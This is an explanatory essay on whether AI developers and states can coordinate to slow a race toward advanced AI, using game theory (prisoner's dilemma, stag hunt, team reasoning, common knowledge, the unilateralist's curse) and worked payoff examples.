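# Human Coordination on Rules for Advanced AI, and Whether Shared Goals Can Replace Enforcement

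## What is the difference between a shared goal and an enforced rule?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and a few governments could regulate those companies or build such systems themselves. Many of the people in charge say that the technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023 the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts the statement among the signs that concern is rising.

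All three companies went on building. The usual explanation is that a company slowing down alone would lose its place to a competitor, and the danger would remain. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

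If these parties are to agree on rules, they need a reason to keep them. They may all want the outcome the rules protect, or they may stand to lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two.

### From shared goals to enforced constraints

A shared goal is an outcome that all the parties want for its own sake. For example, the signers of the 2023 extinction statement want humanity to survive the arrival of advanced AI. The statement contains no duties, so nobody can break it.

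A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of AI systems more capable than people. The company disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a press report that OpenAI never kept the promise. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat a public statement as a weak "commitment device", because whoever goes back on it loses credibility. But they doubt that any realistic commitment of this sort could bind states that believe their survival is at stake.

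A verified commitment is one that lets outsiders check whether a party is doing what it promised. Katzke and Futerman propose such a commitment between the United States and China, in which both would agree not to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would give the other enough access to confirm compliance.

An enforced rule is one whose violations someone detects and penalises. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, backs its duties with fines. No court has comparable authority over the great powers, so they would have to penalise each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss one such scheme, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb the project.

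Katzke and Futerman rightly distinguish verification from enforcement, which are easy to confuse because both involve inspectors. Inspections let each party learn what the other is doing, while penalties make breaking the rule less worthwhile. A shared goal is also compatible with enforcement, since people who all want a rule may still want someone to enforce it, if only so that each can rely on the others to follow it.

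### Hobbes and Hume

The question of whether agreements need penalties is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party has to trust the other to perform later. Hobbes argued that without a government to enforce the agreement, this trust fails partly because words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice. It also fails because whoever performs first fears that the other won't follow, and so "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". If a common power can compel both parties, that fear is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to perform first is obliged to do so.

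Hobbes thought a common aim could not replace an enforced rule for long. People may unite against an enemy and win, but once the enemy is gone, or some of them come to regard him as a friend, their separate interests return them to war with each other. He argued that bees and ants manage without a sovereign because their common good is the same as their private good, but people compete for honour and take pleasure mainly in standing above others, and many think themselves fitter to govern than the rest.

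Hobbes's position is less absolute than its slogan suggests. Earlier in the book, he considers someone who is thinking of cheating a partner who has already kept their side of the agreement. That person needs allies to survive, and a confederation would keep a member who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive allies only if it made a mistake. Allies can therefore punish cheating by expulsion, without a sovereign.

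In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that benevolence to strangers is too weak to counter the love of gain. With enough benevolence, he thought, the rules of justice would be useless. But people can restrain their pursuit of gain out of self-interest once they see where that pursuit leads. I leave you your goods provided that you leave me mine. You see the same advantage, each of us makes this known to the other, and we act on it. Hume called this a convention and denied that it rests on a promise. Two men who row a boat pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". A rule of this kind gains force slowly, as people suffer from breaking it and learn to expect that others will keep it.

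Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* states the condition more exactly. The arrangement benefits everyone if all perform their part, but it "loses all advantage if only one perform". This is true of rowing, because the boat turns in a circle if one man stops pulling while the other continues. Each man may still fear that the other won't row, which is Hobbes's problem of fear, but he has little or no temptation to stop rowing himself. Much of the disagreement between Hume and Hobbes comes down to whether a person gains by breaking an agreement that others keep.

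Hume thought people need government even though they share an interest in justice. In the later section on government, quoted in Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, he describes this interest as "palpable and evident", which makes it puzzling that disorder arises at all. Hume answered that people prefer a small gain now to a larger but more distant one. His remedy was to appoint magistrates whose immediate interest lies in upholding the rules.

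### What makes an agreement stable

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives Hume's idea a precise form. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no party can do better by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather meet at the other's favourite than go to their own alone. Meeting at either shop is stable, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop.

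An agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, when each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, with no outside enforcer. A stable outcome is not necessarily good, and the same situation can have both a good stable outcome and a bad one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms and find this at intermediate levels of disaster risk, where mutual racing (developing capabilities as fast as possible) and mutual pacing (slowing down so that safety work can keep up) are both stable.

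### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back for safety or rush. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The numbers below show how much each developer values each result, after accounting for the risk of disaster.

| | B restrains itself | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| A rushes | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 2, B: 2 |

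If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by restraining itself too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets −2 by restraining itself and 2 by rushing. So rushing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to restrain is not stable, because each developer would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep it.

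Both developers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual rush, and each could sincerely sign a statement saying so. But they disagree about the best outcome, because each would most like to rush alone.

If the payoff for rushing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better to restrain itself when B does, by 3 to 2.5. A still does better to rush when B rushes, by 2 to −2. Mutual restraint is now stable, as mutual rushing already was. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

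Suppose A believes that B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, to A on average, and rushing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above 8/9, about 89 percent. The threshold is this high because A gets −2 if it is the only one to hold back, so even a modest doubt about B is enough to make A rush. With the original payoff of 4, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, p would have to exceed 4/3, which is impossible, so no amount of reassurance about B could make restraint the better choice.

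Public statements may raise p. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is similar to Hume's requirement that the parties express their common interest to each other. But a signature is weak evidence of intent, because a developer that plans to rush also has a reason to sign. Even in the assurance game, it gets 2.5 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival rushes.

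Lowering the lone rusher's payoff by more than 1 point turns the dilemma into an assurance game. The drop could come from a regulator's fine, damage to the company's reputation, or a belief among its leaders that winning the race is worth less than they had thought. In the last case, nobody has imposed anything. Enforcement can go further and make restraint the better choice even against a rival that rushes. In the original table, this would take a guaranteed penalty of more than 4 points on anyone who rushes, and A would then no longer need to predict what B will do. Other approaches work on the parties' motives, through care for each other's payoffs or team reasoning (asking "what should we do?").

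### Which game describes AI?

In an assurance game, credible promises and inspections could be enough, because each developer already wants to restrain itself if the other does. But in a prisoner's dilemma played once, inspections would only record that a developer had broken its promise. Preventing that would require changing the payoffs or the way the developers reason about them.

Theorists have defended both descriptions. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and reason that racing for such an advantage invites war, a loss of control, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. Winning alone is therefore worth little. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone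 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0.

A state that fears losing control of superintelligence might still race to build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If the chance of China building it fell below 10 percent, the United States would hold back, even though its goals had not changed.

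Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive domain) as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination when rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

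On these numbers, that is true only in a narrow sense. A state facing a restrained opponent now gets 3 whether it races or shows restraint, and a state facing a racing opponent still does better by racing. The revised game sits on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, and a small change in the estimated value of winning would turn it into one or the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures, which is reasonable, but the order helps least when two payoffs are tied, as they are here.

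There may be no single right answer for AI as a whole. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) associates races in capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The researchers had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, allowing more than one match per risk, and the average risk fitted three games.

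The parties may also prefer racing to mutual restraint, in which case they face no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, leaving disaster aside, two players who always develop unsafely earn an average of 68 each over the whole race, while two who always develop safely earn 59. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Mutual safety becomes the better result only when the chance that unsafe play ends in disaster exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold depends on the game's payoffs and is not an estimate for real AI. With these payoffs, players share an interest in restraint if they put the risk at 30 percent, but not if they put it at 5 percent.

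Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the harm from losing control as the key variable, in a model of two states where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if that harm is small relative to the prize, and both pause if it is large enough, without needing assurance that the other will. Between these extremes, the states may face an assurance game. If one state is well ahead, the leader may instead pause while the laggard races to overtake it, a case that the table of two equal developers leaves out.

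A developer that misjudges which game it is in loses more by wrongly trusting a rival than by wrongly distrusting one. In the two-developer table, a developer that trusts a rival who then rushes ends up with −2 when it could have had 2. If both developers wrongly assume that the other will rush, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. The first loss is four times the second, so even a developer that believes it is probably in an assurance game has reason to ask for more than the other side's word.

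## Is it enough for the parties to care about each other and the outcome?

In the two-developer game, a developer that counts only its own payoff does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. But the people who run AI companies may also care what happens to their rivals, or to everyone. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the other's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). If developer A rushes alone, it gets 4 and developer B gets −2, so A values that result at 4 − 2w.

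### Adding care to the game

If B restrains itself, A values mutual restraint at 3 + 3w and rushing alone at 4 − 2w, so restraint is at least as good once w reaches 1/5. By rushing alone, A would gain 1 point and B would lose 5, so A needs to care about B only a fifth as much as about itself to give up that point. If both sides care at least this much, mutual restraint is self-enforcing.

Now suppose that B rushes. A values holding back at −2 + 4w and rushing at 2 + 2w, and holding back is the better choice only if w is at least 2. A would have to care about B twice as much as about itself. Even at w = 1, mutual rushing remains self-enforcing, because the joint total is 2 if A holds back alone and 4 if both rush. At w = 1 both developers value each result at this joint total:

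| | B restrains itself | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | 6 | 2 |
| A rushes | 2 | 4 |

These two developers rank all four results identically, so they share a goal about as fully as two parties can. Like Hobbes's bees, they have no private good apart from the common one. Yet both could still rush if each expects the other to. Neither is tempted to cheat, because they care about the same outcome, but each still needs assurance that the other will not rush.

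*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives the thresholds for w, the weight a party puts on the other's payoff relative to its own, in any prisoner's dilemma. Let R be each side's payoff from mutual restraint, T from rushing alone, P from a mutual rush and S from holding back alone. Mutual restraint is self-enforcing if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Restraint is the better choice even against a rival that rushes if w is at least (P − S)/(T − P). A party that cares no more about others than about itself can meet the second condition only if S + T is at least 2P, meaning that one side's restraint leaves the pair no worse off in total than a mutual rush. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) analyses large populations, where the same comparison determines whether altruists cooperate when nobody else does.

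In the two-developer game, S + T is 2 and 2P is 4, so care is not enough. It would be enough if the payoff for holding back alone were 1 instead of −2. Both thresholds would then be 1/2, so a developer with w above 1/2 would hold back whatever its rival did. The payoff could be that high if a developer that held back could easily catch up later, or if one company without a close pursuer were much less likely to cause a disaster than two companies racing each other. So whether care is enough depends partly on the technology, and in particular on how much good one developer's restraint does when the other carries on.

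There is some evidence that people respond to payoffs in roughly this way. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that raised the payoff from mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and kept the others fixed at T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. This change lowers the care needed to resist the temptation to defect from 2 to 1/5, and the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent. Purely selfish players would never have cooperated. But the result doesn't show that care caused the increase, since players who follow some rule of fairness might also cooperate more when the payoff from cooperation is higher.

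### Not knowing how much the other cares

The more a developer cares, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will restrain itself. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p, A should also restrain itself when p is at least (4 − 2w)/(3 + 3w). This threshold is 1 at w = 1/5, so A must be certain of B's restraint, but it falls to 2/3 at w = 1/2 and 1/3 at w = 1.

But A can't observe how much B cares (w). Hashidate treats how much each player cares as private information and finds that the outcome depends on whether a player loses more by not exploiting a cooperator (T − R) or by cooperating with a defector (P − S). If the second loss is larger, as it is for the two developers, each player becomes more willing to cooperate as it grows more confident that the other will. Everyone cooperating and everyone defecting can then both be stable, with the same payoffs and the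 same accurate beliefs about how much people care.

In Hashidate's example, even the least caring player cares enough to cooperate with a sure cooperator. Without that condition, cooperation can collapse. Suppose that each developer in the two-developer game thinks the other's w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average is 1/2, well above the 1/5 that mutual restraint requires. But a rival with w below 1/5 will certainly rush, so developer A can be at most 80 percent confident that B will hold back, and at that level of confidence A needs a w of at least 0.36 to hold back itself. B can work this out too and concludes that A will rush if its w is below 0.36, so B now needs a w of at least 0.53. Repeating the reasoning raises the threshold to 0.77 and then above 1, higher than any developer's w. Both developers therefore rush, although four out of five developers would have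 held back if they had been sure the other would. If both knew that neither had a w below 1/5, mutual restraint would be stable again.

A small chance of meeting someone who doesn't care can therefore undo restraint among people who do. Doubt about one's own judgement makes this worse. Hashidate shows that players who distrust their estimate of the other player will make it more pessimistic, and may defect even when the original estimate was correct and favoured cooperation.

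### Team reasoning

In the table for w = 1, both developers want the 6 and can see how to get it, yet each has reason to restrain itself only if it expects the other to. Game theorists study this puzzle in a simpler game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They get, say, 10 each if both choose high, 9 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently.

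Almost everyone chooses high. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students did so, both when high paid ten times as much as low and when it paid only a ninth more. But standard game theory gives the players no reason for this choice. Each player should choose high if they expect the other to, but the same is true of low. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* points out that this principle describes what people do without explaining it, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

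Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold are among the theorists who think that players of Hi-Lo ask "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what you will do?" The answer is obviously that both should choose high, and each player then does their part. Gold and Sugden have each player reason as follows: I belong to a group, and it is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it and wants its payoff to be as large as possible, and that one combination of actions achieves this. Therefore I should do my part in that combination. This conclusion isn't conditional on the other player doing the same, so the reasoning avoids the circularity.

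Team reasoning differs from care in that it changes who is choosing rather than what each party wants. Gold and Sugden illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which they replace each player's payoff with the average of the two. This produces a version of Hi-Lo, so players who fully adopt the group's interest but reason as individuals still lack a reason to cooperate. The same is true of the two-developer game, where the averages are 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual rush and 1 if only one side holds back (half the totals in the table for w = 1). A team that compares these averages will choose mutual restraint.

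Bacharach thought that people faced with a prisoner's dilemma often fail to see it as a problem for "us". Some notice mainly that both would gain by cooperating, while others notice that the other player could double-cross them. Bacharach compared this with the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A team reasoner then needs a plan that allows for members who never join the team. Suppose that each developer reasons as a team member with probability q and otherwise rushes. If the plan is for team reasoners to restrain themselves, three things can happen:

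- Both are team reasoners, with probability q². Both hold back, and the average payoff is 3, which is 1 more than in a mutual rush.
- Only one is a team reasoner, with probability 2q(1 − q). The average payoff is 1, which is 1 less than in a mutual rush.
- Neither is, with probability (1 − q)². Both rush and get 2, as they would have without the plan.

The plan is worth following only if the first case is at least as likely as the second. This requires q² to be at least 2q(1 − q), which means q must be at least 2/3. If q is lower, the team's best plan is for everyone to rush, and a developer wholly committed to the common good would rush.

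This is a stricter test than the one for fully caring individuals, who need only be one-third confident. Suppose that q is 1/2 and each developer expects any team reasoner to hold back. A fully caring individual would then hold back too, and the average payoff would be 1.75, even though both developers could have had 2 by rushing. Team reasoners avoid this mistake because they compare whole plans.

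It is unclear whether q would reach 2/3 in practice. Gold and Sugden note that 40 to 50 percent of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money. If all those who cooperate were team reasoners, and developers resembled the participants, q would fall short of 2/3. Neither assumption is safe, and executives who have known each other for years may be better or worse than strangers in a laboratory at thinking of themselves as "we".

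### Why join the team, and who is in it?

The economist Ken Binmore rejects the approach as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs already include everything a player wants, then a player who gets more by defecting wants to defect. Anyone who cooperates must have had different payoffs, and so was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what players want when they see themselves as separate agents, but players can also see themselves in other ways. Much of the support for this reply comes from Hi-Lo, where correcting the payoffs, as Binmore advises, doesn't help because the players' interests already coincide completely.

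Even so, a developer might ask why it should take the team's view. Donald Regan held that morality requires it, because each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences. Bacharach instead treated seeing a problem as "ours" as something that happens to people, more readily in some situations than in others, and thought that someone who doesn't see it that way has made no error of reasoning. Margaret Gilbert's work suggests that people can form a team by publicly committing themselves to it, which gives each an obligation to the others. AI companies could do this, but it relies on them to keep their commitments, which is what was in doubt.

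The choice of team matters just as much. Two companies that count only their own interests could reason correctly as a team and agree to divide a market at their customers' expense. A company that sees its country as the team may conclude that its country should win the race. Regan avoided this problem by having those who cooperate pursue everyone's good, not just their own. Susan Hurley suggested asking which possible team would best serve goals that don't depend on team membership. These are good answers for someone who already has such goals, but team reasoning doesn't supply the goals.

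Team reasoning can also leave a developer open to exploitation. If a developer that held back alone got 1 instead of −2, the average payoff would be 2.5, more than the 2 from a mutual rush. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind would then hold back even if it were nearly certain that its rival would take advantage. Sugden's version avoids this because members do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the team and will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it, so that each country binds itself in advance but none has to act alone. This seems the most promising form of team reasoning for rival companies, but each company would again need assurance about the others.

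### Common knowledge as assurance

Assurance can be hard to get even when both sides want the same outcome. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) recalls the classic example of two army divisions that will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. One general sends a message proposing an attack, but won't move without knowing that it arrived. The other confirms, but now needs to know that the confirmation arrived. Each further confirmation creates the same problem, so no number of messages is enough. If both generals see the same signal in plain view of each other, each can immediately be confident that the other saw it, that the other knows they both saw it, and so on.

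This is why a public statement can change what people do without telling anyone anything new. Pinker's *From Game Theory to Gossip* gives the example of the boy who blurts out that the emperor is naked. Everyone had already seen it, but once the boy said it, everyone knew that everyone else had seen it too.

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker measured how much common knowledge affects cooperation, in research described in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). They paired people online as a butcher and a baker, who could each work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs and buns together for a larger one. With private knowledge, a player knew about the gains from working together but didn't know whether the partner did. In two shared knowledge conditions, the player also knew that the partner knew, or that the partner knew that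 the player knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the gains to both. About 15 percent of people tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The four experiments included 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) studied 5,580 participants in a game where a group has to reach a minimum level of contributions. They propose that common knowledge works by making people less uncertain about what others will do. On this account, it raises p, the probability that the other party will cooperate. If we use the butchers and bakers' rates as a rough guide to p in the two-developer game, then with an 85 percent chance that B will restrain itself, A will do so too if its w is at least 0.32. With a 50 percent chance,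 A needs a w of at least 0.71. Common knowledge and care can therefore partly substitute for each other.

However, the comparison favors common knowledge in two ways. Unlike selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma, the butcher and the baker had nothing to gain by letting each other down, and Thomas describes their difficulty as "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". The loudspeaker also gave true information about profits, whereas a company's public statement makes it common knowledge only that the company said something, and its rivals must still decide whether to believe it.

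Strict common knowledge is probably more than anyone needs. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on joint music-making, cites formal work showing that near-certainty works almost as well, provided that everyone is nearly certain, everyone is nearly certain that everyone is, and so on. But people can think they have common knowledge when they don't. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants whether characters in a story were entitled to beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. Participants agreed 63 percent of the time when the characters had witnessed an event together, which is the right answer, but also 23 percent of the time when one had learned of it without the other's knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 people, who struggled to tell common knowledge from merely shared knowledge. Many tried to coordinate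 on too little shared knowledge despite heavy penalties for failure, and a developer that made the same mistake would end up restraining itself while others did not.

### Enmity in a race to build AI

The two-developer game allows only two choices, although real developers can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

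Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the reverse of care (e = 1 − w).

In this model, n teams race to build advanced AI, and none knows its own capability or any rival's. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much capability matters in the race relative to cutting safety. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, where s is the teams' safety level and e is their enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. More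 enmity and more teams both lower safety, while a larger μ raises it because cutting safety then does less to help a team win.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 0.5, so that skimping matters more than skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
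| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But how much it helps depends heavily on what the teams know. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', teams with an enmity of 0.25 take no risks. If each team knows only its own capability, which is probably closest to the position of AI companies today, the same teams still cause a disaster 73 percent of the time. Bringing enmity almost to zero would lower this only to about 67 percent. In this version of the race, friendly teams end up so close together that a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner, so even a slight preference for winning keeps safety low. Reducing enmity helps much more in this case if μ is large.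 At μ = 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.25 lowers the risk from 33 to 13 percent.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. When enmity is 0.25 and teams have no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

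The model's most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know who is ahead. This is consistent with the case for common knowledge, because the information is of a different kind. The butcher and baker learned that they would both gain by working together, while teams that learn who is ahead can judge when cutting corners will benefit them. Teams in the model can't observe each other's level of safety or make promises about it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams with enough trust might agree to be safer than they would otherwise be. They also warn that secrecy about capabilities, which lowers the risk while the race continues, can make that trust harder to build.

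## Why do people who want the same outcome still end up racing?

Developers who care about each other's payoffs as much as their own want the same result, but they may still disagree about how dangerous a particular AI system is. If any of them can release the system alone, the least worried developer's judgment determines whether it is released.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but hardly anyone had. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

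### The arithmetic of acting alone

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, N people each want to take some step only if it would be good for everyone. Each person's estimate of the step's value has its own random error, so if the step is harmful, each has some probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an AI system is too dangerous to release and each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With 20 developers, it is 88 percent.

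No developer in this example is selfish or biased toward release, since each is as likely to overestimate the system's value as to underestimate it. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, more so as the group grows. The highest estimate determines whether anyone releases the system. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

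The 41 percent figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same tests and made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one would err would be 10 percent. But a company that has spent billions on a system has a motive to judge it safe. If that motive doubled each developer's error rate to 20 percent, and their errors were independent, the chance would be 67 percent.

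Competition makes things worse, because one developer's mistake changes the choice facing the others. In the two-developer game, even a fully caring developer holds back only if it is at least one-third confident that its rival will. Suppose there are 20 developers, and one of them going ahead is as bad for the rest as a rushing rival is in that game. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of judging the danger correctly, the chance that the other 19 all do is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. That is below one-third, so even a developer that sees the danger would rush. With only five developers, the chance that the other four all judge correctly is 66 percent, which is enough for it to hold back.

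The curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent, because any one party can block it. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the agreement fails 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only after every signatory ratifies them.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The first of their three ways to do this is to share evidence and argue about it before anyone acts. This may fail because people often still disagree after a full discussion, and the evidence may be dangerous to share.

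People can also correct for the curse privately. Before acting, each person asks what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. A careful bidder does something similar by offering less than their own estimate. In one example, the step is as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors are about as large as the real variation in value. A person who alone can act should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation.

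The last way is to let the group decide, for example by majority vote, while keeping one's own opinion, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous system, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them does so, which is the risk when each acts alone. The chance that three or more do so, enough to win a vote, is under 1 percent.

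That is a large improvement, but it relies on every developer accepting the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the planet when one of them plans to go ahead whatever the outcome. Laws can settle the matter within a country, but the most optimistic country is then the most likely to permit the step.

A vote among those who can build a technology also leaves out people who consider it too dangerous to develop, because they don't acquire the ability to build it. This seems a serious problem for AI, since someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to be running a company that is trying to.

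The main objection to deference is that it would also have blocked many good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts its case against them from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to offset their excess obedience.

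Deferring to others is easier to defend when a mistake can't be undone. It makes more sense to ask a company to wait for others before it releases a system that might be catastrophic than to ask an employee to wait for colleagues' approval before revealing that the system is dangerous.

### How a shared goal can produce a race

Developers may agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about who can be trusted to build it. Suppose that A and B both want only the lowest possible chance of disaster and don't mind which of them succeeds first. A believes that its own AI would carry a 5 percent risk of disaster and B's AI a 25 percent risk, and that rushing adds 5 points to either. If one developer rushes and the other doesn't, the one that rushes finishes first. Otherwise, each has an even chance. A then estimates the risk of disaster as follows:

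| | B restrains itself | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | 15% | 30% |
| A rushes | 10% | 20% |

Developer A expects rushing to lower the risk from 15 to 10 percent if developer B restrains itself, and from 30 to 20 percent if B rushes. B expects the same benefit from rushing, so both rush, and each then expects a 20 percent risk when it could have had 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither developer has selfish motives. Caring more about each other wouldn't help them, because they already want the same thing.

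The result depends on how much more A trusts itself than B, which here is a gap of 20 points. Rushing against a restrained rival seems worthwhile to A as long as the gap is more than twice the danger that rushing adds. If A thought B was only 8 points more dangerous than itself, it would put the risk at 9 percent under mutual restraint and 10 percent if it rushed alone, and the game would be an assurance game. So good evidence that B works carefully could make restraint stable without changing what either side wants.

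Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a choice like this in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

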